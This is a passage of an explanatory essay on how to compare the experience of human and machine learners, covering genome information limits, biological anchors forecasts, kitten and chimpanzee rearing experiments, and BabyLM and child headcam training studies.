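The neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar calculation for the brain in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, and suppose each has 1,000 connections. Naming the neuron at the other end of a connection takes about 37 bits, since 2³⁷ is roughly 10¹¹. The full list would need

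10¹¹ × 1,000 × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

The human genome holds about 6 × 10⁹ bits, so a list of the brain's connections would be some 600,000 times too long to fit in it. The list would fit for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Listing those connections would take fewer than 60,000 bits, and the worm's genome holds about 200 million.

Zador concluded that the human genome must contain compact rules for wiring a brain. He thought that much of what animals do is innate and that training a network on labelled examples resembles evolution at least as much as it resembles an animal's own learning. Although he accepts the limit that Patel relies on, his view is therefore closer to Karpathy's than to Patel's view that most of the learning happens during a lifetime.

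The genome's size is only an upper limit on how much information selection has put there, and estimates of how fast selection adds information differ enormously. In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), the geneticist Motoo Kimura calculated a rate of 0.29 bits per generation, or about 10⁸ bits (12 megabytes) over the past 500 million years. The physicist David MacKay derived a much faster rate in his textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003). In his model, an asexual species gains about one bit per generation, but a sexual one can gain up to roughly √G bits, where G is the size of the genome in bits. Sex shuffles genes, so the number of favourable variants differs between individuals by around √G, and selection can move the average by a similar amount. For a genome of six billion bits, √G is about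 77,000.

Kimura estimated a typical historical rate, while MacKay's figure is a best case for a population that can still improve a great deal. At either rate, evolution could not have stored anything like trillions of weights in the genome, which is too small to hold them.

However, even a small amount of inherited information can greatly reduce the data a learner needs. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz replies to Patel that evolution supplies a good deal of knowledge, or at least the seeds of it, in remarkably few bits. Convolutional networks provide some support for this, since their design takes very little space to describe but can save a great deal of training data.

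Patel's argument rules out a genome that contains a trained brain or a large store of facts. But we can't use it to work out how many words a child would need without her genetic inheritance, because the amount of information a genome stores is different from the amount of learning data it saves.

### New skills after pretraining

Patel's other reply would apply even if the genome were much larger. If pretraining only gives a model what evolution gave humans, a pretrained model should learn new skills with as little teaching and practice as a person needs. But Patel reports that developers use at least hundreds of human experts for each skill, and that a model may attempt one practice task hundreds or thousands of times. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, and an educated programmer doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another language.

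He makes a similar point about driving. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Even if we count the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience, he estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand times as much data. Dubey's experiments with altered video games showed that familiarity with the world helps, but on this estimate it doesn't explain the whole difference.

This argument is stronger than the one about storage because it compares two learners that both start with a lot of knowledge. But it counts only the training that changes a model's weights. A model can also learn an unfamiliar notation or programming tool from a manual in its prompt, sometimes from about as little text as a person would need. In the interview with Karpathy, Patel himself calculated that one version of Llama 3 stores about 0.07 bits in its weights per training token but keeps 320 kilobytes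 of working data per token in its prompt, a 35-million-fold difference.

Storing more doesn't necessarily mean learning more, and the model loses this working data when the conversation ends unless something saves it. A person who learns a language can still use it days later. Patel's comparison seems fair for skills that have to last, but it makes models look much less efficient than they are at tasks that fit in one prompt.

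### The genome as training code

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposes a different comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), using the example of a program that learns to play Pac-Man.

| Human | Pac-Man program |
|---|---|
| Genome | Code for training and running the program |
| Learning within a lifetime | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained program |

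This table leaves out evolution because the engineers who write the code take its place. The genome corresponds to the code, which contains the objective and the optimiser as well as the architecture. On this view, everything a child inherits corresponds to what engineers settle before training, and none of it is training data.

Byrnes mainly wanted to predict how people will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with human-like general abilities. He expects them to design its learning algorithm by hand. He argues that automated search works best for programs that take little compute to run and are too complicated to write, such as image classifiers, whereas learning algorithms take a lot of compute and rest on fairly simple principles. He acknowledges that GPT-3 is a partial exception, because training produced a network that can itself learn in a limited sense, but he doubts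 this kind of learning is enough for AGI.

That exception matters more for counting experience than for Byrnes's forecast. If training on text produces a system that can learn, it does part of what evolution did for humans, as Karpathy suggests. Byrnes's table and Karpathy's comparison can both be useful, because training gives a language model knowledge, as childhood does for a person, and an ability to learn, as evolution did for humans.

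In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope gives another reason to keep evolution apart from a lifetime's learning. He describes learning as a process that runs inside evolution. An animal learns throughout its life, but everything in its brain is lost when it dies. Only its genes pass to its offspring, and selection slightly changes how common each gene is. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, the time evolution takes to make one step.

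Engineers training a language model keep its weights, and each new batch of text adjusts what earlier batches produced. They don't follow the process Pope describes, which would mean running a billion training steps, deleting the weights, making a small change to the code and starting again, millions of times. Pope was arguing against the prediction that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead as human abilities did, but his description also shows why we shouldn't add our ancestors' experiences to our own. A child inherits none of what her ancestors saw, and at most, what she inherits depends partly on which of them had children.

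Humans also pass on what they learn through culture. Pope estimates that if even one ten-thousandth of what a generation learns reaches the next, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. The figure is only illustrative, because it treats one brain update as equal to one step of evolution. Culture is easier to classify than evolution because it reaches a child through speech, books and demonstrations, which are already part of her experience. It also reaches a language model, since people wrote most of the text it is trained on.

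### Seventeen orders of magnitude

Forecasts of AI can depend on where we decide learning starts. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. She used several comparisons with biology and measured each in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

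One estimate treats a human lifetime as the training run. Cotra took the brain to perform the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and an upbringing to last about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years:

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP

Another treats evolution as the training run. It adds up the activity of all nervous systems since the first animals with neurons, about 10²⁵ operations per second for 10¹⁶ seconds:

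10²⁵ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The evolution figure is 10¹⁷ times the lifetime figure. DeepSeek's larger V4 model uses 49 billion of its weights for each token, and its main training run covered 33 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the run needed about 6 × 49 × 10⁹ × 33 × 10¹² ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP. This is ten times the lifetime figure and 10⁻¹⁶ of the evolution figure.

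Cotra gave 5% of her weight to the lifetime estimate and 10% to the evolution estimate, so she considered neither likely. Most of the rest went to estimates in between. One of these assumed that the AI would have about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, which treats the genome as something training has to find rather than as a record of everything evolution processed.

The evolution figure includes the activity of every nervous system that has ever existed, though almost none of that activity affected the human genome. An engineer who could aim directly at a good learning algorithm might need far less. The lifetime figure, however, covers only the learning of a brain that already has such an algorithm, so it leaves out the work of finding one.

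Which figure applies depends on when the learner begins. If it begins at birth, evolution belongs with the architecture, the objective and the optimiser, and the training data is a few hundred million words plus other sensory input. If it begins with the first animals that had neurons, the genome is something the lineage has learned, and the training data includes the environments that selected it.

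A comparison of human and machine experience should start both at equivalent points. If evolution counts as part of a human's training, the decades in which engineers tried out designs on data and discarded the ones that worked badly should count as part of the machine's. Starting the machine at random weights leaves that history out, so the human should then start at birth.

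## What would it mean to give a human and a machine the same diet?

Even if the child starts at birth and the network starts at random weights, we still have to decide what counts as the same experience from then on. Suppose a child watches a film and an engineer feeds the same file to a network. The network receives every pixel of every frame. The child sees sharply only the spot she is looking at, misses a scene while she plays with the cat, and asks her father why the man is crying. Someone could reasonably say that they had the same diet because they were given the same film, or that they didn't because different information reached each of them.

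"The same diet" can mean at least five things:

| What must be the same | What can still differ | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Raw signals: the light, sound or text that arrives | What the senses pass on, what the learner attends to, what it already knows | Does this input contain enough to learn from? |
| Filtered signals: what is left after the senses have done their work | Attention, memory, earlier learning | Does the difference lie deeper than the eye and ear? |
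| Practice: the examples, attempts and feedback on one task | Everything learned before the task began | How does each learner go about this task from here on? |
| Opportunities: the surroundings, the possible actions and the way others respond | The data each learner ends up with | How would this learner turn out if it grew up here? |
| History: all experience, including evolution | Very little, because evolution also built the learner | What did it take to produce the whole ability? |

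### Before and after the senses

A researcher can easily give two networks the same raw signals, because both can read the same file. The researcher can also show that file to a person on a screen, but Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, explains why this can mislead. He uses the example of *adversarial* pictures, which are altered so slightly that people notice nothing, yet can make a network call an orange a power drill. The network reads exact pixel values, while a person sees the picture through a screen and her eyes, which may lose the alteration before it reaches her brain. The different responses therefore may not prove, as some researchers concluded, that people and machines process information in very different ways.

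Elsayed and colleagues (2018) tested this by putting a model of the retina in front of several networks and looking for alterations that still made the networks misclassify images. To get a cat classified as a dog, the researchers had to add features that also look doglike to people. People who saw the altered pictures briefly tended to answer "dog".

Matching filtered signals is therefore better for finding out whether two learners think differently, but it requires deciding where the filtering ends. The retina is nerve tissue, and it compresses the output of about a hundred million light-sensitive cells into about a million nerve fibres. Treating it as a filter moves part of the learner into the diet. If the boundary is set further into the brain, the "signal" depends on what the person has already learned, since a page of Greek looks different to someone who reads Greek. The tokeniser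 raises the same problem in a language model.

Firestone's broader argument uses the distinction in linguistics between *competence*, which is what a system knows, and *performance*, which is what it does when tested. A baby who drops her toys may know that things fall but have poor control of her hands. Firestone wants researchers to rule out such explanations before they call a difference between people and machines deep. They can give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or give each a version of the task that suits it.

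Limiting people to a machine's options can reveal similarities between them. Some networks must choose labels from a fixed list, which helps explain why they confidently label meaningless patterns as "crossword puzzle" or "bagel". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, people's answers agreed with the networks' more often than chance would predict.

Other differences remain after this treatment. Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all nine stayed at or near chance. On one version of the problem, people needed six examples, while the best network showed no detectable learning after a million. Firestone reasonably took this as a deep difference between people and those networks. Tartaglini and colleagues (2023) later found that some pretrained transformers learn the distinction and apply it to new kinds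 of pictures, so not all neural networks fail at this task.

A fair test doesn't require a shared diet, though, and Firestone sometimes conflates the two. He counts the networks that learned to use shape from repainted photographs as an example of fairer testing. But a model retina changes only the input to a trained network, whereas retraining changes what the network has learned. Training on the repainted photographs showed that the architecture could acquire a preference for shape, not that the original network already had one and couldn't express it.

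### The same lessons after different lives

Researchers can also give people and machines the same training without first working out what reaches the brain. In *Feature Blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) taught people and convolutional networks to sort the same unfamiliar objects into categories. Each category had a typical overall shape and a second clue, such as a small patch of a certain colour in a certain place. After training, the researchers separated the clues to see which ones each learner had used.

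People mostly went by shape. They overlooked many of the other clues, even when those predicted the category better, and they failed to learn when the objects had no useful overall shape. The networks preferred the other clues and relied on them more when they were more reliable. Even a network that had already learned to favour shape, with its main layers frozen, did the same.

The lessons can't explain the difference between the people and the networks, because both had the same ones. Malhotra and colleagues conclude that constraints on human thinking play a large part, which is plausible, but the people in the experiment had also spent years among cups, dogs and chairs, whose shapes matter far more than a coloured spot. Using invented objects rules out earlier experience of those particular objects, but not of objects in general. The frozen network was a good attempt to answer this objection,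 since it also started with a preference for shape, but it had learned that preference from still photographs rather than from years of picking things up.

The American psychologist Winthrop Kellogg made a similar complaint about animal research in *Humanizing the ape* (1931). If an ape can learn laboratory tricks in an eighth of its waking life, he asked, doesn't it also learn a great deal in the other seven-eighths? He argued that children who lived in cages and came out for an hour or two of testing a day would probably behave much like captive apes.

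The practice that people bring to a task is also hard to count. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors* (2021), the philosopher Cameron Buckner warns against *anthropofabulation*, his word for judging animals and machines against an exaggerated picture of human ability. Psychologists have compared children sitting on a caregiver's lap with chimpanzees facing a stranger through Plexiglas, and then attributed the result to species. Buckner thinks critics of neural networks make a similar mistake when they say that people learn from one example. An adult may be able to copy an unfamiliar written character after seeing it once, but she has been drawing letters since childhood.

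Buckner would count ten minutes with a new toy as tens of thousands of examples rather than one. People need about ten to twelve pictures a second to see continuous motion, and at that rate ten minutes supplies 6,000 to 7,200 views. The brain may then replay the experience many times during sleep, which would add to the count.

These numbers favor the networks, because successive views of a toy are nearly identical. Replay also reuses experiences the brain has already had, so if it counts as extra practice for the infant, each of a network's repeated passes over its training set should count too. Buckner is still right that "one example" is the wrong number. He adds that nobody can fairly hold one-shot learning against networks until we know how much practice lies behind it, but until then nobody should declare infants and networks equally efficient either.

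### Choosing what to see

Two animals can see nearly the same things and learn very different amounts. *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior* (Held and Hein, 1963) showed this with pairs of kittens. Most lived in darkness until one of each pair was strong enough to pull the other. Then, for three hours a day, one kitten walked inside a striped drum while a system of bars and chains carried its partner through the same turns in a gondola. The stripes looked the same all the way round, so both kittens had much the same view.

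The researchers then tested them on a *visual cliff*, a sheet of glass with a surface just beneath one side and a deep drop beneath the other. The kittens that had walked always stepped down on the shallow side, while those that had ridden chose it only about half the time. The kittens that had ridden also didn't stretch out their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface. After two days of running around in a lit room, they behaved normally.

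The two kittens had similar eyes and similar views, so they had roughly the same diet by either signal-based definition, but only one kitten's steps changed what it saw. Held and Hein concluded that this link is necessary for learning to guide movement by sight. A kitten whose steps achieve nothing may also stop paying attention, which could explain part of the result. Richard Walk and others (1988) reported that kittens which couldn't walk around, but had moving toys to watch, learned to avoid the deep side too. On either explanation, what a kitten learned from what it saw depended on what it was doing.

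Outside such an apparatus, a learner's actions also decide what it will see next. Let hₜ be everything a learner has seen and done up to time t. Its rule for acting, π, picks an action aₜ, and the world, W, supplies the next observation:

aₜ = π(hₜ)

xₜ₊₁ = W(hₜ, aₜ)

The training diet D is the list of observations x₁, x₂, x₃, …. A different architecture will usually produce a different policy π, and so a different D, even if the world W stays the same. An experimenter can put two learners in the same world and let their data differ, or give both the same data, in which case at least one of them receives observations that its own actions did not determine.

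DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had both kinds of diet. According to Buckner, it learned from more than 160,000 recorded human games and then from over 100 million games against itself. Its opponent Lee Sedol can't have played more than 50,000 games in his life. A program with another architecture could have studied the same recorded games, but it would have played different games against itself.

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) repeated the kitten experiment with machines in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained pairs of networks on Atari video games. One network learned by playing, and the other learned from the same records in the same order. The two had the same architecture and differed only in their starting weights, yet the passive one usually played far worse. It could overestimate the value of a move that its partner seldom made, and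 it couldn't correct the error by trying the move itself.

Architecture and data can vary independently when the learner doesn't affect what data it receives. McCoy and colleagues could give every network the same sentences because the networks' behavior had no effect on which sentences they received. The same is true of language models while they learn to predict a fixed body of text. Once a system learns from its own attempts, changing the architecture changes the data too. Researchers can still record the data each learner collects and train the other on it, but then they are also testing how well each one learns from data that another learner collected.

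### A chimpanzee in the family

Kellogg and Kellogg (1933), in *The Ape and the Child*, describe an attempt to give two very different learners the same opportunities. Some children who had reportedly grown up among animals never fully adapted to human society, and Winthrop Kellogg and his wife Luella wondered whether upbringing had held these children back or something had been wrong from the start. Leaving a healthy baby in the jungle would have helped to settle the matter, but the Kelloggs called this "legally dangerous and morally outrageous" and brought an ape into their home instead.

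Gua, a chimpanzee, was seven and a half months old when she joined the Kelloggs, whose son Donald was ten months old. For nine months they dressed, fed, cuddled and corrected the two in the same way, as nearly as they could. They never caged Gua or treated her as a pet. If the two developed differently in the same surroundings, the Kelloggs planned to attribute the difference to heredity.

Gua was better than Donald at eating with a spoon, drinking from a glass, opening doors and doing as she was told. Donald explored and imitated more. By the end, he responded to phrases containing 107 different words and Gua to phrases containing 95. Neither learned to talk in that time.

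The Kelloggs also gave both infants equal practice on one task, learning invented names for three new objects, such as "reet" for a piece of garden hose. They asked for each object nearly a hundred times, and both infants did little better than chance. These similar results would have been a very poor guide to how much language each infant would eventually learn.

Treating Donald and Gua equally was difficult. The Kelloggs thought a one-year-old chimpanzee was about as physically mature as a child of at least two, so Donald and Gua were at different stages of development at the same age. They also recognised that Gua's reactions changed her situation, which in turn changed how she reacted. For example, Gua didn't babble, so she didn't get the replies that a babbling child gets.

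Each infant was also part of the other's surroundings. Gua grew up with a human companion, and Donald, who was supposed to show how a child develops in an ordinary home, grew up with a chimpanzee. Benjamin and Bruce (1982) recount in *From Bottle-Fed Chimp to Bottlenose Dolphin* that Donald began to copy Gua's food bark at 14 months and had a vocabulary of three words at 19 months. They suggest that this may be one reason the experiment ended, though the Kelloggs never gave a reason. The Kelloggs blamed his slow speech partly on the constant testing and the shortage of other children.

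The experiment is still useful. If we want to know how a chimpanzee would turn out in a human family, the answers she fails to draw from people are part of the result. They are a problem only if we want to know what her brain would have made of Donald's exact experience. Her failure to speak is also ambiguous because chimpanzees have the wrong vocal tract for English. Later researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases, but Firestone notes that his vocabulary stayed far behind that of children with similar experience, and he never acquired the grammar.

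A robot in a family home would raise the same difficulty. Even if it had cameras to see with and hands to reach the same toys, it would have a child's opportunities to learn only if people talked to it as they talk to a child.

### A person who reads trillions of words

Requiring the same history would remove all these remaining differences, but also most of what we wanted to compare. Evolution made the human brain, so a learner that had been through all of human evolution would have a human brain too. This definition suits someone estimating the total resources needed to produce an ability, but not someone asking what a different learner would have done with our experience.

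People who ask that question usually also say that a human who had read everything a language model has read wouldn't make its mistakes. An ordinary reader would need 283,000 years to read the 25 trillion words in DeepSeek's corpus, so to imagine a person who had read them all, we have to change something about her.

- **She could live for 283,000 years.** To benefit from what she read in the first thousand, she would need a very different memory from ours. If she forgot nearly all of it, it is doubtful whether she would have had the model's diet in any useful sense.
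- **She could read it all in 80 years.** That means about 14,900 words a second, some 3,500 times the normal speed. A nerve impulse lasts about a thousandth of a second, in which time 15 words would go by.
- **She could share the work with some 3,500 other people.** Engineers do this with networks, where copies process different text at the same time and then combine the changes to their weights. People have no way of merging their brains, so each reader could only tell the others about her share.

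"A human with the model's data" could refer to any of these different beings. On the philosopher David Lewis's account, a claim about what would have happened is true if it holds in the imaginable situations most like the real one. It isn't obvious whether a person with an enormous lifespan is more like us than a person with an enormously fast brain. The answer depends on which alternative we choose, as it does with the strength of a cause.

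Some claims may hold for all of them. People seem to avoid the reversal curse with simple facts, and there is no obvious reason why a longer life or faster reading would change that. But the number of facts she could recall from 25 trillion words depends entirely on the memory we decide to give her, so we would be assuming the answer.

Giving a machine a child's diet is easier than the reverse, at least for words. Engineers can limit a language model to the number of words a child gets by training it on less text, without changing the architecture. But to give it what the child sees and touches as well, they have to add cameras and new inputs to the network, which changes the architecture along with the data.

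### The half that researchers can run

In his 2023 talk *Language Models and Human Language Acquisition*, Warstadt listed the pharaoh Psamtik, the emperor Frederick II and James IV of Scotland as rulers who had carried out language-deprivation experiments, though the stories may well be legends. Modern researchers can't run such experiments on children, but they can run them on networks. *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (2024) points out that researchers have full control over a network's training data, which they never have with a human learner.

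Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, propose training models that have no significant advantage over people, because the best language models of the time learned from about a thousand times as many words as a typical child hears. If a model without a significant advantage learns a rule, the rule is learnable from what a child receives.

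This argument requires only that the model's diet be no richer than the child's. A text-only model can't see, touch or ask questions, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) stresses how much more interactive and embodied human learning is. These disadvantages make a model's success more impressive.

It is still difficult to check that a machine's diet is "no richer" than a child's, because a diet can be poorer in one way and richer in another. A transcript of everything a child heard leaves out faces and tone of voice, but its words are already separated, the coughs and mumbling are gone, and the network can go through it dozens of times. Nobody knows how to weigh these advantages against what the transcript lacks, such as the sight of someone pointing at an object. The psychologist Bowers, in *The successes and failures of Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that the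 training environment matches a human's poorly even for models trained on as much language as a child hears, or on video from a camera on one child's head.

A single machine can still be a counterexample to a general claim about learning. People find it harder to learn a language after a certain age, and some researchers have suspected that this *critical period* results from experience alone, because the first language interferes with the second. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024) found that language models keep far more of their ability to learn late in training than people do with age. So experience doesn't necessarily produce a critical period in every learner. The paper presents its results as only weak evidence that people's critical period is innate, which seems right, because networks differ from people in many other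 ways.

Training machines on human-scale data fills in one more cell of the comparison, but it leaves another empty. The scores here are invented:

| Learner | Human diet | Machine diet |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 90% | Nobody can run this |
| Machine | 60% | 85% |

From these three scores, we could tell that the larger diet raised the machine's score by 25 points and that the human was 30 points ahead on the human diet. We don't have a score for the human on the machine's diet, so anyone who says that a person who had read what the model read would know better is guessing. If the effects of learner and diet simply added up, she would score 90 + 25 = 115%, which is impossible. The extra data must therefore help her less than it helps the machine, and it might not help her at all.

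## What have experiments with human-like diets found?

Researchers have trained many models on data similar to what a child receives, though they can't run the reverse experiment of raising a child on a language model's training data. Some of these datasets match the number of words a child hears, others match what a child sees, and all of them leave out much of a child's experience.

Suppose a network trained on its usual diet differs from people in some way. If the difference disappears when researchers train the same network on a more human-like diet, the usual diet caused it in that architecture, though another architecture might have behaved like people on either diet. If the difference remains, the result is less informative, because the cause may be the architecture, the objective, or a part of human experience that the new diet still lacks. Showing that a difference disappeared requires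 training on both diets, but many studies report results only for the human-like diet.

### A hundred million words

BabyLM, a competition held every year since 2023, limits models to an amount of language that a child might hear. Models in its Strict track train on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by early adolescence. The limit in the Strict-Small track is 10 million words.

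The competition's training text only partly resembles the language children hear. The organisers supply 100 million words, of which 28 million come from transcribed conversations with children, 26 million from children's stories and 22 million from film subtitles (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). Entrants may use other text instead. The models also train on the same text repeatedly. At first entrants could repeat it as often as they liked, but since 2025 the organisers have capped the total number of words a model processes at ten times the word limit, partly because they thought no child hears the same sentence hundreds of times.

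ELC-BERT won the first BabyLM Challenge with an unusual architecture, in which each layer received a weighted mix of the outputs of all earlier layers. Hu, Mueller and colleagues (2024) report in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* that later work got similar scores without this change, so the architecture may not explain the win.

Most of the leading entries since then have changed the objective or the data. The table gives the 2024 winners, the 2025 winners on language tasks (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*), and a multilingual entry that was in first place when it was submitted (Edman and Fraser, 2026, *Qwenfant*). The tests changed from year to year, so scores are comparable only within a row.

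| Round | Leading entry | Most distinctive change | Score | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, 100 million words | GPT-BERT | Predicts the next word and also fills gaps | 75.7 | 64.8 |
| 2024, 10 million words | GPT-BERT | The same | 70.4 | 61.6 |
| 2025, 100 million words | Simple Diffusion | Fills varying numbers of gaps | 58.4 | 63.0 |
| 2025, 10 million words | AMLM-Hard-Decay | Practises on the words it finds hardest | 58.3 | 57.3 |
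| 2026, three languages | Qwenfant | A language model rewrites the text | 52.4 | 45.9 |

GPT-BERT's success is hard to credit to its training objective alone. Its designers also changed its attention and the connections between its layers, and they replaced most of the training text. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026), a third of the new mix came from BabyLM's collection, a third from educational web pages and a third from Cosmopedia, which is text written by a larger language model. Only about 10% of the words were speech to or by children. In 2025 the organisers retrained GPT-BERT under the new reading limit and used it as a baseline, and no entry with 100 million words beat it on language tasks.

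Hu, Mueller and colleagues tried to separate the effects of different methods statistically across the 2024 entries. After they accounted for a team's other methods, a new dataset was associated with a score 4.8 points higher, a new objective with 4.5 points and a new architecture with 3.5. Attempts to build in a linguistic bias were associated with scores 7.3 points lower. The choice of base architecture had no statistically significant effect, and a recurrent network did about as well as many transformers.

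These figures do not measure each method's share of the progress. Teams chose their own methods, so a method could look effective because good teams preferred it. The analysis also left out interactions because the statistical model did not converge with them included.

Edman and Fraser's account of their own entry separates the effects more clearly because they added their changes in steps. Their model began with an average score of 39.5 on the public tests. Joining short lines into longer passages raised it to 45.8. Using a language model to shorten the passages and translate them into Dutch and Chinese raised it to 48.5. A larger network raised it to 49.3, and splitting text into single characters raised it to 50.2. Changes to the data therefore accounted for 9.0 of the 10.7 points gained, at least when made in that order.

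But the larger network helped only after they changed how they fine-tuned it for the individual tests. With the original method, enlarging the network lowered the average score from 48.5 to 36.2. The better text also didn't make the diet more human, because it lacked the "uh" and "you know" of real speech, and the model that rewrote it had learned from far more text than any child hears.

The leading Strict-Small entry on 8 September 2026 also reworked its training text. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe how Qiushi Engine, an AI system that ran the research itself, rewrote passages more concisely and changed which words its model had to predict. The entry scored 42.25, against 41.80 for the best entry from another team. New architectures can still do well. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that two models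 with modified attention ranked sixth and seventh of 55 in the Strict track.

### Children's talk or an encyclopedia

*Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (Vaira, Chavales and Nugues, 2026) used the same architectures and training procedure on two kinds of text, which makes the effect of childlike text easier to identify than in a competition where entrants may change everything. One corpus was BabyLM's collection, in which the typical item is five words long, and the other was the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, in which the typical article is 318 words long.

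The grammar test was BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is acceptable. In another test, the model read about objects moving between boxes and had to pick out what a box now contained. The table gives results for a network with 58 million weights, averaged over two seeds.

| Training text | Grammar | Tracking objects |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million words | BabyLM ahead by 7.6 points | Britannica ahead by 19.6 points |
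| 37 million words | BabyLM ahead by 10.6 points | Britannica ahead by 4.9 points |

Across the networks and seeds, BabyLM's text was better for grammar in all 20 comparisons, and Britannica was better for tracking objects in 18. The tracking result is less stable than it appears. The network in the table had also learned to imitate two larger networks trained on the same text. Without that step, and with 10 million words of training text, Britannica led on tracking by 3 points with one seed and trailed by 6 with the other. Still, neither text was better for both skills, so whether a childlike diet helps a network depends on what one tests.

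Bazin and colleagues compared results across studies and found no consistent benefit from training on speech to children, or on speech of any kind. In one study they cite, GPT-2 networks trained on 4.3 million words got the same BLiMP score whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. They argue that a good model of an infant should be sensitive to an infant's input, and conclude that networks and infants learn differently.

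They offer two explanations. Speech to children may be no more informative than adult text, in which case children must have different inductive biases from networks. Or children may respond to something that networks can't pick up, such as whether the speaker is their caretaker. The second explanation needn't involve the architecture. A transcript identifies the child's mother only by a label at the start of a line, so the difference may lie in a part of the diet that wasn't matched.

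The gap between these models and people also depends on what is tested. Trained on 100 million words, GPT-BERT scored 86.1% on BLiMP, about 2.5 points below the average individual. Pooling the judgements of 20 people gives a stricter standard of 96%. Charpentier and colleagues found that some BabyLM models did about as well on this test as a Llama model with 70 billion weights, so trillions of extra words seem to improve a model's grasp of ordinary grammar only a little. But networks trained on human-sized amounts of language scored close to chance on the question-formation part of PoSH-Bench.

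World knowledge is another weak point. On a test of basic facts about objects and people, most of the 2024 entries scored near chance (50%), and GPT-BERT did best with 58.4%. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* reports a best Strict score of 59.5% for 2026. These models may need more text, a different architecture, or visual experience of how objects behave.

### One child's eyes and ears

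Adding pictures to the BabyLM training data didn't help. No entry in the track for text and images beat the organisers' baselines in 2024 or 2025, and the organisers merged it into the other tracks in 2026. But most of the pictures were captioned web photographs, which poorly match what a child sees while people talk.

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang, Orhan and Lake (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of video, with transcribed speech, from a camera worn on one child's head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network learned by matching each utterance to a frame from about the same moment and distinguishing that frame from those paired with other utterances.

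The researchers then gave the network a word and four frames from the child's recordings, and it picked the right frame 61.6% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned web images, got 66.7%. On clean pictures of objects from outside the recordings, the network's accuracy fell to 34.7%, so some of its success may have depended on seeing the same rooms and toys in training and testing.

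This experiment matched the child's viewpoint, the words the child heard and roughly when they were spoken. It covered only about 1% of the child's waking hours, and the network couldn't reach for a ball, follow a parent's gaze or ask what something was. The network also had the advantages of a clean transcript and repeated passes through the data. Its success shows that a fairly general learner can connect some words to objects using a small part of one child's experience. The network's poor score on unfamiliar pictures could be due to either the architecture or the missing experience.

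The result might also have been specific to that child. The recordings come from SAYCam, which *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) describes as containing 221 hours from one child, 141 from a second and 137 from a third. In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning through a child's egocentric input*, Vong and Lake (2025) transcribed the speech automatically and trained several architectures on each child's data. Each child's recordings were enough for networks to learn some words and apply them to new pictures. What the networks learned varied with the child whose recordings they were trained on, which is a difference in diet.

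This diet is hard to learn from because people often talk about things a child isn't looking at. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience using multimodal language models* (2025) found that moments such as hearing "look at the ball" with a ball in view are relatively rare at home compared with the data that engineers use. *Objects Before Words* (2026) notes that the object may appear a little before or after the frame the network receives. The network in that study still did the original matching task, but it also learned about objects from added nearby frames. This changed both the diet and the objective, so any improvement over the earlier network couldn't be due to the architecture alone.

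Larger collections have since appeared. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) trains two kinds of model on BabyView, which holds 863 hours of video from 31 children aged 6 to 30 months. That is more video than SAYCam, but an average of only 28 hours per child. Training a network on all of it therefore tests what infants' views contain better than it tests what one infant could learn.

Nobody has recorded a whole childhood, so the effect of a full visual diet has to be extrapolated. *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity* (2023) trained vision transformers on up to 5,000 hours of mostly first-person video. From the trend, it estimates that a network with 2.5 billion weights, trained on 20,000 hours of sharper video, would recognise the objects in ImageNet about as well as people. If that is right, closing the present gap in object recognition wouldn't require a specially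 human architecture. But the experiment used much smaller networks and far less video than the estimate assumes, and much of that video came from adults.

### What people look at, and how babies see it

An experimenter can also keep ordinary photographs but choose categories that matter more to people. ImageNet's 1,000 categories include about 120 breeds of dog, more than most people need to tell apart. In *An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning yields better models of human vision*, Mehrer and colleagues (2021) built *ecoset*, an alternative with more than 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories. They chose categories whose names are common words for concrete things.

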